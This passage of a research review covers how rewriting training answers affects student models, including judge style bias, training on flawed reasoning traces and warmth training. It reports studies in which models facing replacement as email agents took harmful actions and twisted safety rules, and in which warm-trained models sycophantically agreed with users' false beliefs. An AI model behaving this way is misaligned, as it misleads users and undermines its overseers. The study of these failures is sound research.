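Style control can also take away credit a model deserves. Suppose a student model answers 100 math questions. In 50 answers it works through the steps, which makes them longer than the baseline's, and it wins 70% of those comparisons. The other 50 answers skip the steps and are as long as the baseline's, and it wins 40% of those. Its raw win rate is 55%, but a regression on length would put its win rate at 40% if all its answers were as short as the baseline's.

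If the judge is merely biased toward long answers, 40% is the better figure. If the worked steps make the final answers correct more often, the other 15 points reflect a real improvement and the adjustment wrongly removes them. The verdicts and lengths are the same in both cases, so no regression on them can determine which is true. Li and colleagues give this kind of step-by-step explanation as an example of something that could both improve and lengthen an answer.

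Scale AI's control for loading time may remove some credit for better answers along with the credit for being slow. Voters preferred answers that took longer to load, and Scale AI suggests that people may take the delay as a sign of careful thought. But some of the slower models were reasoning for longer, and the versions of Claude with extended thinking did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

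This matters especially for rewritten answers, because the length-controlled win rate leaves out any benefit from added explanation, including improved correctness. A study should therefore report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. The gain in substance may not lie between them, since tone can inflate both.

Changing only an answer's presentation, as Soumik did with markdown, measures a judge's bias more reliably than a regression does, which is why Li and colleagues planned randomized trials. However, each feature of style needs a separate trial.

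### Giving the judge a reference answer

Another approach is to help the judge recognize a correct answer. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* tests this on pairs of answers where people have chosen the better one. GPT-4o first answers each instruction, and a weaker model then judges the pair with GPT-4o's answer in its prompt as a reference. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human choice.

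The table gives averages for 11 judges, in percent. The five test sets include the adversarial part of LLMBar.

| Judge's prompt | Reference | All five sets | Adversarial set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt from LLMBar | No | 72.3 | 61.7 |
| The researchers' own prompt | No | 73.7 | 67.8 |
| LLMBar's prompt with a reference | Yes | 74.0 | 66.3 |
| RefMatch: choose the answer more like the reference | Yes | 77.7 | 74.1 |
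| RefEval: use the reference to check facts and quality | Yes | 79.1 | 74.9 |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 6.8 points overall and 13.2 on the adversarial set. Part of this gain comes from better instructions to the judge. Compared with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, RefEval gains 5.4 points overall and 7.1 on the adversarial set, which is a fairer estimate of what the reference contributes. Putting a reference in the prompt helped much less than also explaining how to use it.

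The weakest judges gained most from references. Llama 3 8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, but Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.2% to 85.9%. GPT-4o rose only from 86.9% to 87.6% when it judged with references it had written itself. This makes sense if a reference mainly supplies knowledge that the judge lacks. In a separate test on the adversarial set, human-edited references also helped stronger judges.

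Giving the judge a reference doesn't remove style from its verdict, though. RefEval's prompt has the judge check facts against the reference, but also consider how closely each answer matches it and mark down content that goes beyond it. RefMatch goes further and has the judge match answers to the reference on both meaning and style. It still came within 1.4 points of RefEval, so a judge can do nearly as well by choosing the answer that most resembles GPT-4o's.

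In a study of rewriting, the evaluation could become circular if the same model, or a close relative, rewrites the training answers and writes the judge's references. A student trained on answers rewritten by GPT-4o mini will probably sound more like GPT-4o mini, so it will resemble that model's references more closely whether or not its answers are right. The references should come from people or from an unrelated model. Researchers could also write each reference in several styles and check whether the judge's verdicts change.

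RevisEval (Zhang et al., 2025) generates a reference adapted to each response it evaluates instead of using one fixed reference. A correct but unusually worded response should therefore lose fewer points for its wording. However, a reference adapted from a faulty response may keep the fault, and the judge would then have nothing to check it against.

*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* also uses the references for training, and scores the results only by win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. One of its comparisons shows how much resemblance can contribute to such a score. Every student started as the same Llama 3 8B model, already trained on DeepSeek-V3's answers, and then learned to prefer some of its own answers over others. The methods differed in how they chose the preferred answers.

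| How the method chose the preferred answers | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.9 | 42.2 |
| Overlap of words with DeepSeek-V3's answer (ROUGE) | 56.4 | 52.1 |
| The student's own judgment, without a reference | 67.5 | 53.8 |
| The student's own judgment, with DeepSeek-V3's answer as reference | 73.1 | 58.7 |

Choosing answers by counting the words and word pairs they shared with the reference raised the Arena-Hard score by almost ten points, nearly as much as using the student's own judgment did. Shared words can be correct facts or familiar phrases, and a win rate doesn't separate the two, so this result doesn't show whether the gain was in style or correctness.

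Results with weaker references are even harder to interpret. With references from GPT-4o mini, the last method scored 58.3 on Arena-Hard, almost the same as with references from DeepSeek-V3, but only 44.4 on AlpacaEval. If better references had simply taught the student to be right more often, its score on Arena-Hard, the harder benchmark, would probably have risen clearly too.

### Known answers and checkable instructions

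Scores on correctness benchmarks, such as the SOS-Bench collection from Feuer and colleagues, don't depend on a judge's stylistic preferences, because a wrong multiple-choice answer is still wrong however warm its tone.

Checking final answers against an answer key covers only part of what a rewriter changes. It misses errors in the explanation around a correct answer, and it leaves out requests that have no answer key, such as help wording a difficult letter.

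Style can still affect these scores if the scoring script rejects a correct answer for its form. Whoever runs the test should read a sample of the answers marked wrong and count those that are wrong only in form.

Checkable instruction tests, such as IFEval, cover some open-ended writing. Their prompts contain requirements that a script can verify, such as "use exactly three bullet points" or "answer in fewer than 50 words". These tests are useful for rewritten answers because a student that has learned to add a greeting and a closing remark to everything may start to break such limits. But they don't check facts, so an answer about the Boardwalk club can pass with three bullet points that each name the wrong band. The requirements also tend to be easy to program, which leaves out requests such as "explain this to a nervous beginner".

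Evidence from actual use may eventually help separate style from correctness. Since June 2026, Arena has had a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, based on people's own sessions. One of its measures tracks how often an agent's commands fail. Another falls when users have to correct the agent. An agent's tone doesn't change whether a command runs, but these measures need many real users, and the command measure still relies on a language model to decide what counts as a failure.

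### What a study of rewriting should measure

Researchers still test reference-guided training on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard in 2026. These benchmarks can still separate small students from one another, but they have less room for strong models. DeepSeek-V3, from the end of 2024, already scores 94.9 on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge. Their low cost is a good reason to keep both benchmarks in a study of small students, provided they aren't the only evidence.

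The following measurements would cover most of the gaps. Each should compare a student model trained on the original answers with one trained on rewritten answers to the same questions.

| Measurement | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong and declined answers on factual questions, as three separate figures | Changes in accuracy and in willingness to answer | Errors in anything beyond the short answer |
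| Accuracy in math and code, with a check of answers that failed only on form | Better or worse use of skills | Good results from bad reasoning |
| A checkable instruction test | Habits of style that get in the way of requests | Whether the content is true |
| A check of the individual claims in open-ended answers | Errors in added explanation | Missing information; claims nobody can verify |
| Win rates from at least two judges, raw and style-controlled | Whether judges prefer the answers, and how far length and layout explain it | Tone, unless the regression includes it |
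| Win rates after a model has put both students' answers into the same plain style | Differences that remain without the original tone and layout | Errors that the restyling model adds or repairs |

The restyled comparison in the last row deserves more use than it gets. Feuer and colleagues restyled answers to test a judge, but the technique can also test a student. Suppose the student trained on rewritten answers wins 60% of direct comparisons with the other student. If it wins only 50% after both sets of answers are put in the same plain style, its lead came from presentation. If it still wins 60%, the lead came from something else, and the claim check can help show whether its answers are more accurate or only contain more information. Researchers should check a sample by hand to confirm that restyling did not change the claims.

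The style-controlled figures don't require writing a new regression, because LMArena's *arena rank* provides the code behind its leaderboards. References for a judge are also cheap, since DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 instructions cost about $40. Checking individual claims is likely to be the most expensive part, because someone has to find out whether each claim is true.

The size of the tests matters as much as which tests are chosen. With 1,000 factual questions and an accuracy of 41%, each score has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a real gain of two points would look like noise. Comparing the students question by question is more sensitive. Suppose only one student is right on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and on 60 of those it is the student trained on rewritten answers. The gain is still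 two points, but its standard error is only about one point. This standard error accounts for the choice of questions but not for random variation between training runs, so each student also needs several training runs.

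## Whether added explanation teaches reasoning or only its form

Added explanation is the part of a rewrite most likely to teach more than style, since it can show the student model how to get from a question to an answer. But the student could also copy the explanation's form, with its ordered steps, a calculation in each and a conclusion at the end, without learning the reasoning. ReAlign's gain in mathematics came from reorganized explanations and could reflect either learned reasoning or copied form. Researchers can test for this by introducing errors into an explanation's content while keeping its form. If students learn only the form, they should improve as much from the flawed explanations as from sound ones.

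Most of these experiments use reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to a final answer.

### Solutions that end in a wrong answer

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small base models on three kinds of solutions: solutions written by people, model-written solutions with the right final answer, and model-written solutions with a wrong final answer, which developers would normally discard. The model-written solutions came from Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger tuned model from Google. It attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers kept one attempt of each kind.

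The table gives each student's best accuracy during training, in percent. MBPP is a set of short Python programming tasks.

| Test and student | Untrained, four examples in the prompt | Human solutions | Gemma's, wrong answers | Gemma's, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
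| MATH, Gemma 2 2B | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 8B | 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| MBPP, Gemma 2 2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
| MBPP, Qwen2.5 1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |

The most striking result is on GSM8K, where Llama scored 20 points higher after training on 594 solutions that all had wrong answers than after training on human solutions. But training on human solutions only brought Llama to the score it could already reach with four examples in its prompt, so part of the gap is because the human solutions taught it very little.

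On GSM8K, training on the wrong-answer solutions also worked slightly better than training on the right-answer ones, possibly because of how the problems were chosen. Gemma rarely failed, so its wrong answers come from the harder problems, while the right-answer set is a random sample.

The evidence from MATH is weaker. With 500 test problems, each score has a standard error of almost two points, and reporting the best score during training favors runs whose scores fluctuate more. Averaged over all runs, Llama did slightly worse with the wrong-answer solutions (15%) than with the human ones (17%). Qwen, which already solved 53% of the MATH problems without examples, also did better with human solutions.

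Chandra and colleagues think one cause is familiarity. To test this, they had Gemma-2-27B-IT paraphrase the human MATH solutions, with instructions to keep them correct and add no details. Accuracy rose from 17% to 20% for Gemma 2 2B and from 30% to 37% for Gemma 2 9B. The 9B model did better with the paraphrases than with the 27B model's own solutions that reached the right answer, which raised its accuracy to 34%. On MBPP, paraphrasing added 5 to 18 points.

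The paraphrases clearly helped, but familiarity may not be the reason, since perplexity fell only from 4.00 to 3.87. In the printed example, the paraphrase, unlike the human solution, spells out the formula for a circle's area and ends with a standard "Final Answer" line. The formula adds a little substance, and the last line may have taught students to give answers that are easier to score.

### Right steps in a wrong solution

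A solution can fail because of a single bad step. Suppose each of its *s* steps is right with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the final answer is wrong whenever any step is wrong. Among the solutions with wrong answers, the expected share of right steps is

$$\frac{q - q^s}{1 - q^s}$$

If each of five reasoning steps is independently correct with probability *q* = 0.9, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, then on average 76% of the steps in wrong answers are correct. A training set of only wrong answers could therefore contain mostly correct reasoning.

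Chandra and colleagues found something similar when they read 40 solutions by hand, half from Gemma and half from a 14B Qwen model. Thirteen of the 20 solutions with wrong answers had only minor problems, while six of the 20 with right answers had faulty reasoning.

In one problem, a student must choose four of six courses, including English and at least one of algebra and geometry. There are 9 valid combinations. One of Gemma's solutions gets 9 by counting the same three combinations three times. Another correctly divides the problem into three cases (both math courses, only algebra, and only geometry), but counts 6 combinations instead of 3 in two of them and gets 15. A filter that checks final answers would keep the first solution and discard the second, although the second has the better method.

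Student models that learn from solutions with wrong answers may therefore be learning from the correct steps in them. Testing whether form alone is enough requires solutions that are wrong throughout, so Chandra and colleagues prompted Gemma to write some. One problem asks how many lemons make 4 gallons of lemonade if 24 lemons make 32 gallons. The flawed solution uses the square root of the number of lemons and the cube root of the number of gallons, and arrives at 9.26 lemons instead of 3.

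They mixed these solutions with ones that reached the right answer and trained Gemma 2 2B on the mix. A lower starting loss means the text was more familiar to the student.

| Training solutions | Accuracy on MATH | Starting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's, right answers | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% completely flawed | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% completely flawed | 12% | 0.58 |
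| 100% completely flawed | 8% | 0.59 |
| Human | 17% | 0.86 |

All the mixtures were about equally familiar to the student, so familiarity can't explain the fall from 23% to 8%. The student trained only on flawed solutions did worse than the untrained model, which scored 12% without examples. This is the clearest evidence that students learn more than an explanation's form. The results also suggest that a rewriter's occasional mistakes may do limited harm, since this student learned about as much from the set with 25% nonsense as from correct human solutions.

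Correct answers mattered more in Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. Students trained on Gemma's successful attempts scored 34–38%, compared with 16–21% for those trained on failed attempts. Training on failed attempts still helped, since the untrained models scored 0% without examples and 6–16% with four. Chandra and colleagues had discarded failed attempts that broke the rules, so the students may have learned what a legal attempt looks like.

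Later studies differ on how much training on bad solutions harms a model. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that low-quality solutions broadly hurt performance outside the training domain, while long, verified traces consistently help. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) reports that right-answer traces improved Qwen2.5-14B more in mathematics, but wrong-answer traces brought broader gains in other kinds of reasoning. Both findings could be true if the low-quality solutions contained more bad steps than the wrong-answer traces did.

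### Right answers after wrong explanations

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) kept every final answer correct and changed only the explanation, or trace, before it. The questions were about a passage that the student could read. Each trace named the question type, then quoted the relevant fact from the passage. Simple rules generated the traces, so the researchers could deliberately make them correct or wrong.

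One question asks where Morus Hasratyan worked while he was also at Haigazian University in 1965–66. The correct trace quotes his job at the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A wrong trace might quote a job he held in 1959 but still give the museum as the answer.

CoTemp consists of questions like this one about overlapping events. MARCO has real questions from Bing users, with long web passages, and bAbI has short artificial reading puzzles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

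| Test and student | Trained on answers only | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.2 1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp, Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO, Qwen3 1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI, Qwen3 1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI, Llama 3.2 1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

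The two small students did best with wrong traces on CoTemp, correct traces on MARCO, and no traces on bAbI. For the larger Llama, correct traces beat wrong ones on CoTemp, so the advantage of wrong traces may apply only to very small models.

On CoTemp and bAbI, training on correct traces never beat training on answers alone. The explanation may have been unnecessary because the answer was already in the passage. It could also do harm, because a student that has learned to follow its trace will follow a mistaken one too. After training on correct traces, Qwen identified the question type correctly only 47% of the time on CoTemp. Students trained on wrong traces learned to ignore them. In one test answer, for example, the small Llama quoted a job at a Royal Air Force college but then correctly answered with the museum.

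The MARCO results are harder to interpret. Students trained on wrong traces picked out the relevant passage more often than students trained on correct ones (53% against 41% for Qwen, 44% against 21% for Llama), so it is unclear how wrong those traces were. Qwen's 3.4% after training on answers alone also looks like a setup problem, because the smaller Llama scored 33.4%.

Bhambri and colleagues conclude from a statistical test that whether a trace is correct is independent of whether the answer is correct. But failing to find a connection does not prove that none exists. The test also covered only student models trained on wrong traces, and the connection had already been removed from their training data.

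They also trained students on long traces from DeepSeek's R1 model, on GPT-4o mini's summaries and explanations of those traces, and on the correct rule-based traces. R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, and the rule-based traces gave the lowest. But when 100 people rated how well the traces helped them understand an answer, R1's traces scored lowest, at 3.31 out of 5, compared with 4.53 for the summaries and 4.86 for the rule-based traces. Making an explanation clearer to readers can therefore make it worse as training material.

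### Explanations removed or reworded

Explanations matter more in word problems, where the answer depends on the steps. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) compared student models trained with and without explanations. They wanted to stop competitors from copying a model by training on its output, so they looked for rewrites that would make its traces useless to a student. The table gives the students' accuracy on GSM8K.

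| Training answers | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 30.1% | 57.7% | 74.9% |
| Rewritten traces | 5.9% | 8.6% | 13.6% |
| Final answers only | 4.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |

The larger Llama may have scored 57.7% with traces and only 5.2% without them because training on bare answers stopped it from writing out its working. Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 69% of GSM8K before any training in Chandra and colleagues' tests, but only 6% here after training on bare answers. It must already have had most of the ability, and it probably stopped writing out its working because the training answers contained none. The low scores in the last row therefore reflect the effect of skipping the working, and they are weak evidence of how much a student learns from traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies this loss of written working in small reasoning models by tracking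 how often they still write a complete trace during training.

The rewritten traces do not test the effect of wrong content either. The most effective prompt asked for dense, formal, technical language that a layperson would struggle to follow. Final answers were right more often after rewriting (91.6%, up from 88.8%) because the rewriter fixed some errors. A Gemini model rated 150 of the rewritten MATH solutions 3.90 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 3.97 for the originals. But nobody checked that the rewrites kept every step, so missing steps, as well as difficult wording, may have hurt the students' performance.

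When Ma and colleagues prompted the original model to solve the problems in the same technical language from the start, students learned about as well as from ordinary traces. This makes wording alone a less likely cause. Either the rewriter had removed something useful, or the original model, which has only seven billion parameters, mostly did not follow the style instruction.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, give better evidence on wording. They changed Gemma 3 12B's internal activations as it wrote, to push its solutions toward one of four styles: thinking aloud, technical jargon, a digression about an irrelevant problem, or a false start that it later corrected. Gemma's answers stayed mostly right, but student models trained on a mixture of these solutions lost roughly 6 to 12 points in mathematics.

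They then had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rewrite the solutions in plain, consistent language, prompting it to keep every fact, calculation and step and remove only irrelevant remarks. Students could learn from the rewritten solutions again, whereas simple paraphrasing by an older model had not helped. This is close to what developers want from a rewriter, and it raised accuracy on tests with known answers. However, Ngo and Chattopadhyay noticed that the rewriter could alter the reasoning in long solutions, so the content may not have stayed exactly the same.

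### New explanations for the same answers

A rewriter can also write a new explanation and leave the answer unchanged. *TraceForge* (Wang, 2026) did this with 5,000 examples of Claude Fable 5 working as a coding agent. Wang trained a generator on reasoning traces from Qwen3.8-Max, then gave it each of Fable 5's answers and had it write a trace leading to that answer. The student model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, is from the same family as Qwen3.8-Max.

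On two programming tests, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, the student scored 64.6% and 52.4% with Fable 5's own traces, and 68.3% and 59.5% with the new traces. Wang suspects that the student learns more easily from the style of its own model family.

The lead on HumanEval+ is six problems, and each student had only one training run. Scores also varied widely during training. The student trained on Fable 5's traces went from 66% on HumanEval+ to 34% and back to 65%, and at one point it was ten points ahead of the other student. The MBPP+ result is more convincing because the student trained on the new traces led at all five checkpoints. Wang, who is promoting a service that sells such traces, acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate style. The generator is also given the answer before it writes, so its traces may contain fewer detours than the originals.

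In a second comparison, Wang paired answers from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with traces from either the same generator or an earlier method, Trace Inversion. The student scored 59% and 60% on the two tests with the generator's traces, but only 4% and 7% with those from Trace Inversion. The two sets of traces differed in substance as well as style. According to Wang, the Trace Inversion traces often restated the answer instead of deriving it, and the student trained on them tended to get stuck in loops.

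In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), student models had a much lower training loss on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 than on traces from gpt-oss-120b, but training on the R1 traces led to worse results on reasoning benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to R1's frequent branching into alternative approaches. Removing the traces with the most branching improved results by an average of 3.6% across five benchmarks. So how a trace organizes the search for an answer can matter more than how predictable its wording is to the student.

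### Reasons for a behavior

Rewriters also add explanation to answers that involve no calculation, for instance by giving the reason for a refusal. A student model could learn to apply that reason in new situations or only to recite it.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, compared three versions of a document on how a model should behave. The first contained only five rules. The second had the same rules and explained the values behind each, while the third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. For each version, the researchers trained Qwen models on the same amount of text, first on texts discussing the document and then on answers that followed it. They tested the models as email agents at a company that was about to replace them, a situation unlike anything in the training answers.

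Adding either subrules or explanations to the rules reduced harmful actions, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the researchers matched the length of the two longer versions, the extra benefit must come from what the explanations contain, at least on this measure.

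In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) instead held the decision fixed. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which a model turns down a chance to act unethically. Sonnet 4's rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained more reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. To get that reasoning, however, they gave the model that wrote the examples extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, which may have changed the examples in other ways too.

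Their other dataset uses a form of reference-guided rewriting. Claude answers people who ask for advice about ethical dilemmas, then rewrites each answer with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude as a guide. Training on the rewritten answers reduced misconduct to about 1%, compared with 19% without the rewriting. The rewriting alone had a large effect on behavior, but it could change the advice as well as the reasons for it.

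What a model learns about reasons can also be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a fictional charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit cut this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

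## Whether a change of tone changes what a model says is true

Making an answer friendlier should not change its claims, whereas adding an explanation adds new ones. If a model trained on friendlier answers learns only their style, it should sound warmer and be right as often as before. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this on five models and found that the warmer versions made more mistakes.

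### Five models trained on warmer answers

They sampled conversations with ChatGPT that users had shared online, drawing equally from six types, including factual questions, advice, coding and refusals. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as if the user's closest friend were speaking, with instructions to preserve every fact. They then trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten answers. All five models were already instruction-tuned.

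The tests covered general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical exam questions reworded as questions about a relative (MedQA), and conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers against an answer key. It agreed with two human markers 90% and 86% of the time.

Training on warm answers raised the probability of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

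In another version of the test, the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with such a belief. With such a suggestion, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the preprint of the same study, reports a gap of 7.6 points without a suggestion, so the suggestion accounts for only about 3.4 points of the difference.

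The preprint also gives results for each model. The table shows how many points of accuracy each one lost through warm training.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User suggests a wrong answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
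| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Three models lost much more accuracy when the user expressed sadness than on plain questions, but Mistral Small and GPT-4o lost less. The smallest model lost almost no accuracy unless the user expressed a feeling or a belief.

### What the controls rule out

A model that had forgotten facts would also make more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues checked for this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Four models stayed within three points of their original scores on both tests. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 63.8% to 55.2% on MMLU. A general loss of knowledge or reasoning is therefore unlikely in the larger models. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so weakened safeguards are an unlikely cause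 of the mistakes.

However, a multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so tone has little room to affect it. Giving the models the MedQA questions in both formats would have been a closer comparison, because both scores would then depend on the same medical facts.

Differences in length explain little of the increase in errors. The warm answers averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models' answers, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. After adjusting for length, the error rate of the warm answers was still 6.99 points higher. However, the adjustment counts all characters equally, and an answer that opens with two sentences of sympathy has less room for facts than a plain answer of the same length.

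Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers, written to be direct, concise and unemotional. Depending on the model and the situation, the cold models made anything from 3 points more errors to 13 points fewer, so the conversations and the training procedure alone can't explain the warm models' extra errors. The cold answers also make it less likely that the cause was facts lost in rewriting. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced them by removing the warmth from the warm answers, so a fact lost in the first rewrite would usually be missing from both sets.

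Cold training, however, raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on plain questions from 78% to 85%, so the accuracy gap between warm and cold students overstates the harm done by warmth. The comparison is also less controlled for GPT-4o, which needed a lower learning rate for the cold answers.

In the last control, Ibrahim and colleagues did no training and instead put the request for warmth in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This had a weaker and less consistent effect than training did. Qwen's accuracy fell 4 points on plain questions and 9 when the user suggested a wrong answer. A prompt can't erase knowledge, so these losses must come from how the model used or reported what it knew. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B became 4 points more accurate on plain questions, but lost 3 to 4 points when the user expressed anger or sadness along with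 a wrong suggestion.

Changes in how often the models declined to answer may also have contributed. Except on the disinformation test, the scoring left out refusals and "I don't know" answers. On MedQA, the original Llama 3.1 70B declined 633 times out of 14,000, its cold version 710 times and its warm version only 50 times. If the warm version attempted the questions that the original had skipped and got them wrong, this could add up to four points to its error rate on that test. This can't explain the results in general, because Mistral Small declined more often after warm training and still lost the most accuracy on plain questions.

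### A changed readiness to correct the user

The warm and cold students trained on answers to the same questions with largely the same facts, so the warm ones are unlikely to have learned false claims about medicine or history from the data. Training might change a model's knowledge, how it uses that knowledge, or what it will assert, and the last fits the results best. The warm models could still answer MMLU questions correctly, but in free text they became less likely to contradict a user, particularly a sad one.

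In one printed answer, the warm Mistral Small responded to a question about whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina. It wrote that many believe he escaped, conceded that there is no definitive proof, and then listed supposed evidence. In another, the warm GPT-4o was asked which war without US participation had the most casualties. It named World War II, then contradicted that answer by adding that the United States had played a significant role in the war.

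But errors also rose on TriviaQA, where plain trivia questions give the model nobody to contradict. Training for warmth may therefore also have made the models worse at using what they know, or they may have picked up a chatty register in which people state things carelessly.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from, or that human raters rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training. In either case, a student model trained to be warmer could also learn to agree more. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), shifting a model's internal activity away from sycophancy also made its answers less warm, which offers some support for this idea. Results from role-play are mixed. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic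 than the same models playing less agreeable ones, but playing any character usually made a model less sycophantic than playing none.

### When reassurance is a claim

The instructions for the warm rewrites required GPT-4o to keep all facts, but also to offer reassurance and encouragement and validate the user's feelings. These instructions can conflict. Suppose a user asks whether to see a doctor about a mole that has changed color, and the original answer is yes. Here are four invented additions to that answer.

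| Addition | New claim |
|---|---|
| I'm so glad you asked me about this. | None about the mole |
| It's natural to feel worried. | None about the mole |
| Most of these turn out to be harmless. | The risk is low |
| You were right not to rush to the doctor. | Waiting was sensible |

Only the first two additions are purely stylistic. The third may be true but makes the advice less urgent, and the fourth undermines the advice. A student model trained on enough additions like the fourth learns that a warm answer sides with the user.

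The number of rewrites that contain such claims is uncertain, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of them with the originals. Even if all 50 had been faultless, up to about 6% of the full set, or some 200 answers, could still have been altered. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, checked 100 rewrites that GPT-4o had made for a similar purpose and judged that 95 preserved the content. Even a few percent may matter, since Baines and colleagues sharply changed a model's choices by replacing 2% of its training examples.

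The cold answers don't show whether tone alone changes what a model says is true, because GPT-4o had instructions to remove reassurance and validation from them along with the friendly wording. Separating the effects of tone and reassurance would require another set of answers that are friendly and informal but never comfort the user or take the user's side.

Wording that states no fact about the world can still teach a student model more than tone. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that models trained on a speaker's reactions took on beliefs that would explain those reactions. In one comparison, the training changed how often models answered "I don't know" without a statistically significant change in factual accuracy.

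If the trouble comes from what the warm answers say, different warm answers should avoid it. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training on warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Cheung and Yang tried a similar approach, rewriting the users' messages to be blunt and skeptical and the answers to be warm but calming. Students trained on these conversations became warmer but went along with fewer improper requests than students trained on ordinary warm rewrites. The study was about safety, however, and did not test whether the students corrected factual mistakes. Features of style other than tone can also weaken safety behavior. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on a particular style makes models more vulnerable to harmful requests in that style.

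### A conversational tone without the comfort

One earlier experiment used a friendly tone with little or no reassurance and reported no harm. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, wanted answers that sound natural when a voice assistant reads them aloud. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote questions and answers from Wikipedia passages, then rephrased each answer conversationally without changing its meaning. Marquardt and Brule kept an answer only if it scored at least 75 on the Flesch reading-ease scale, which gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences.

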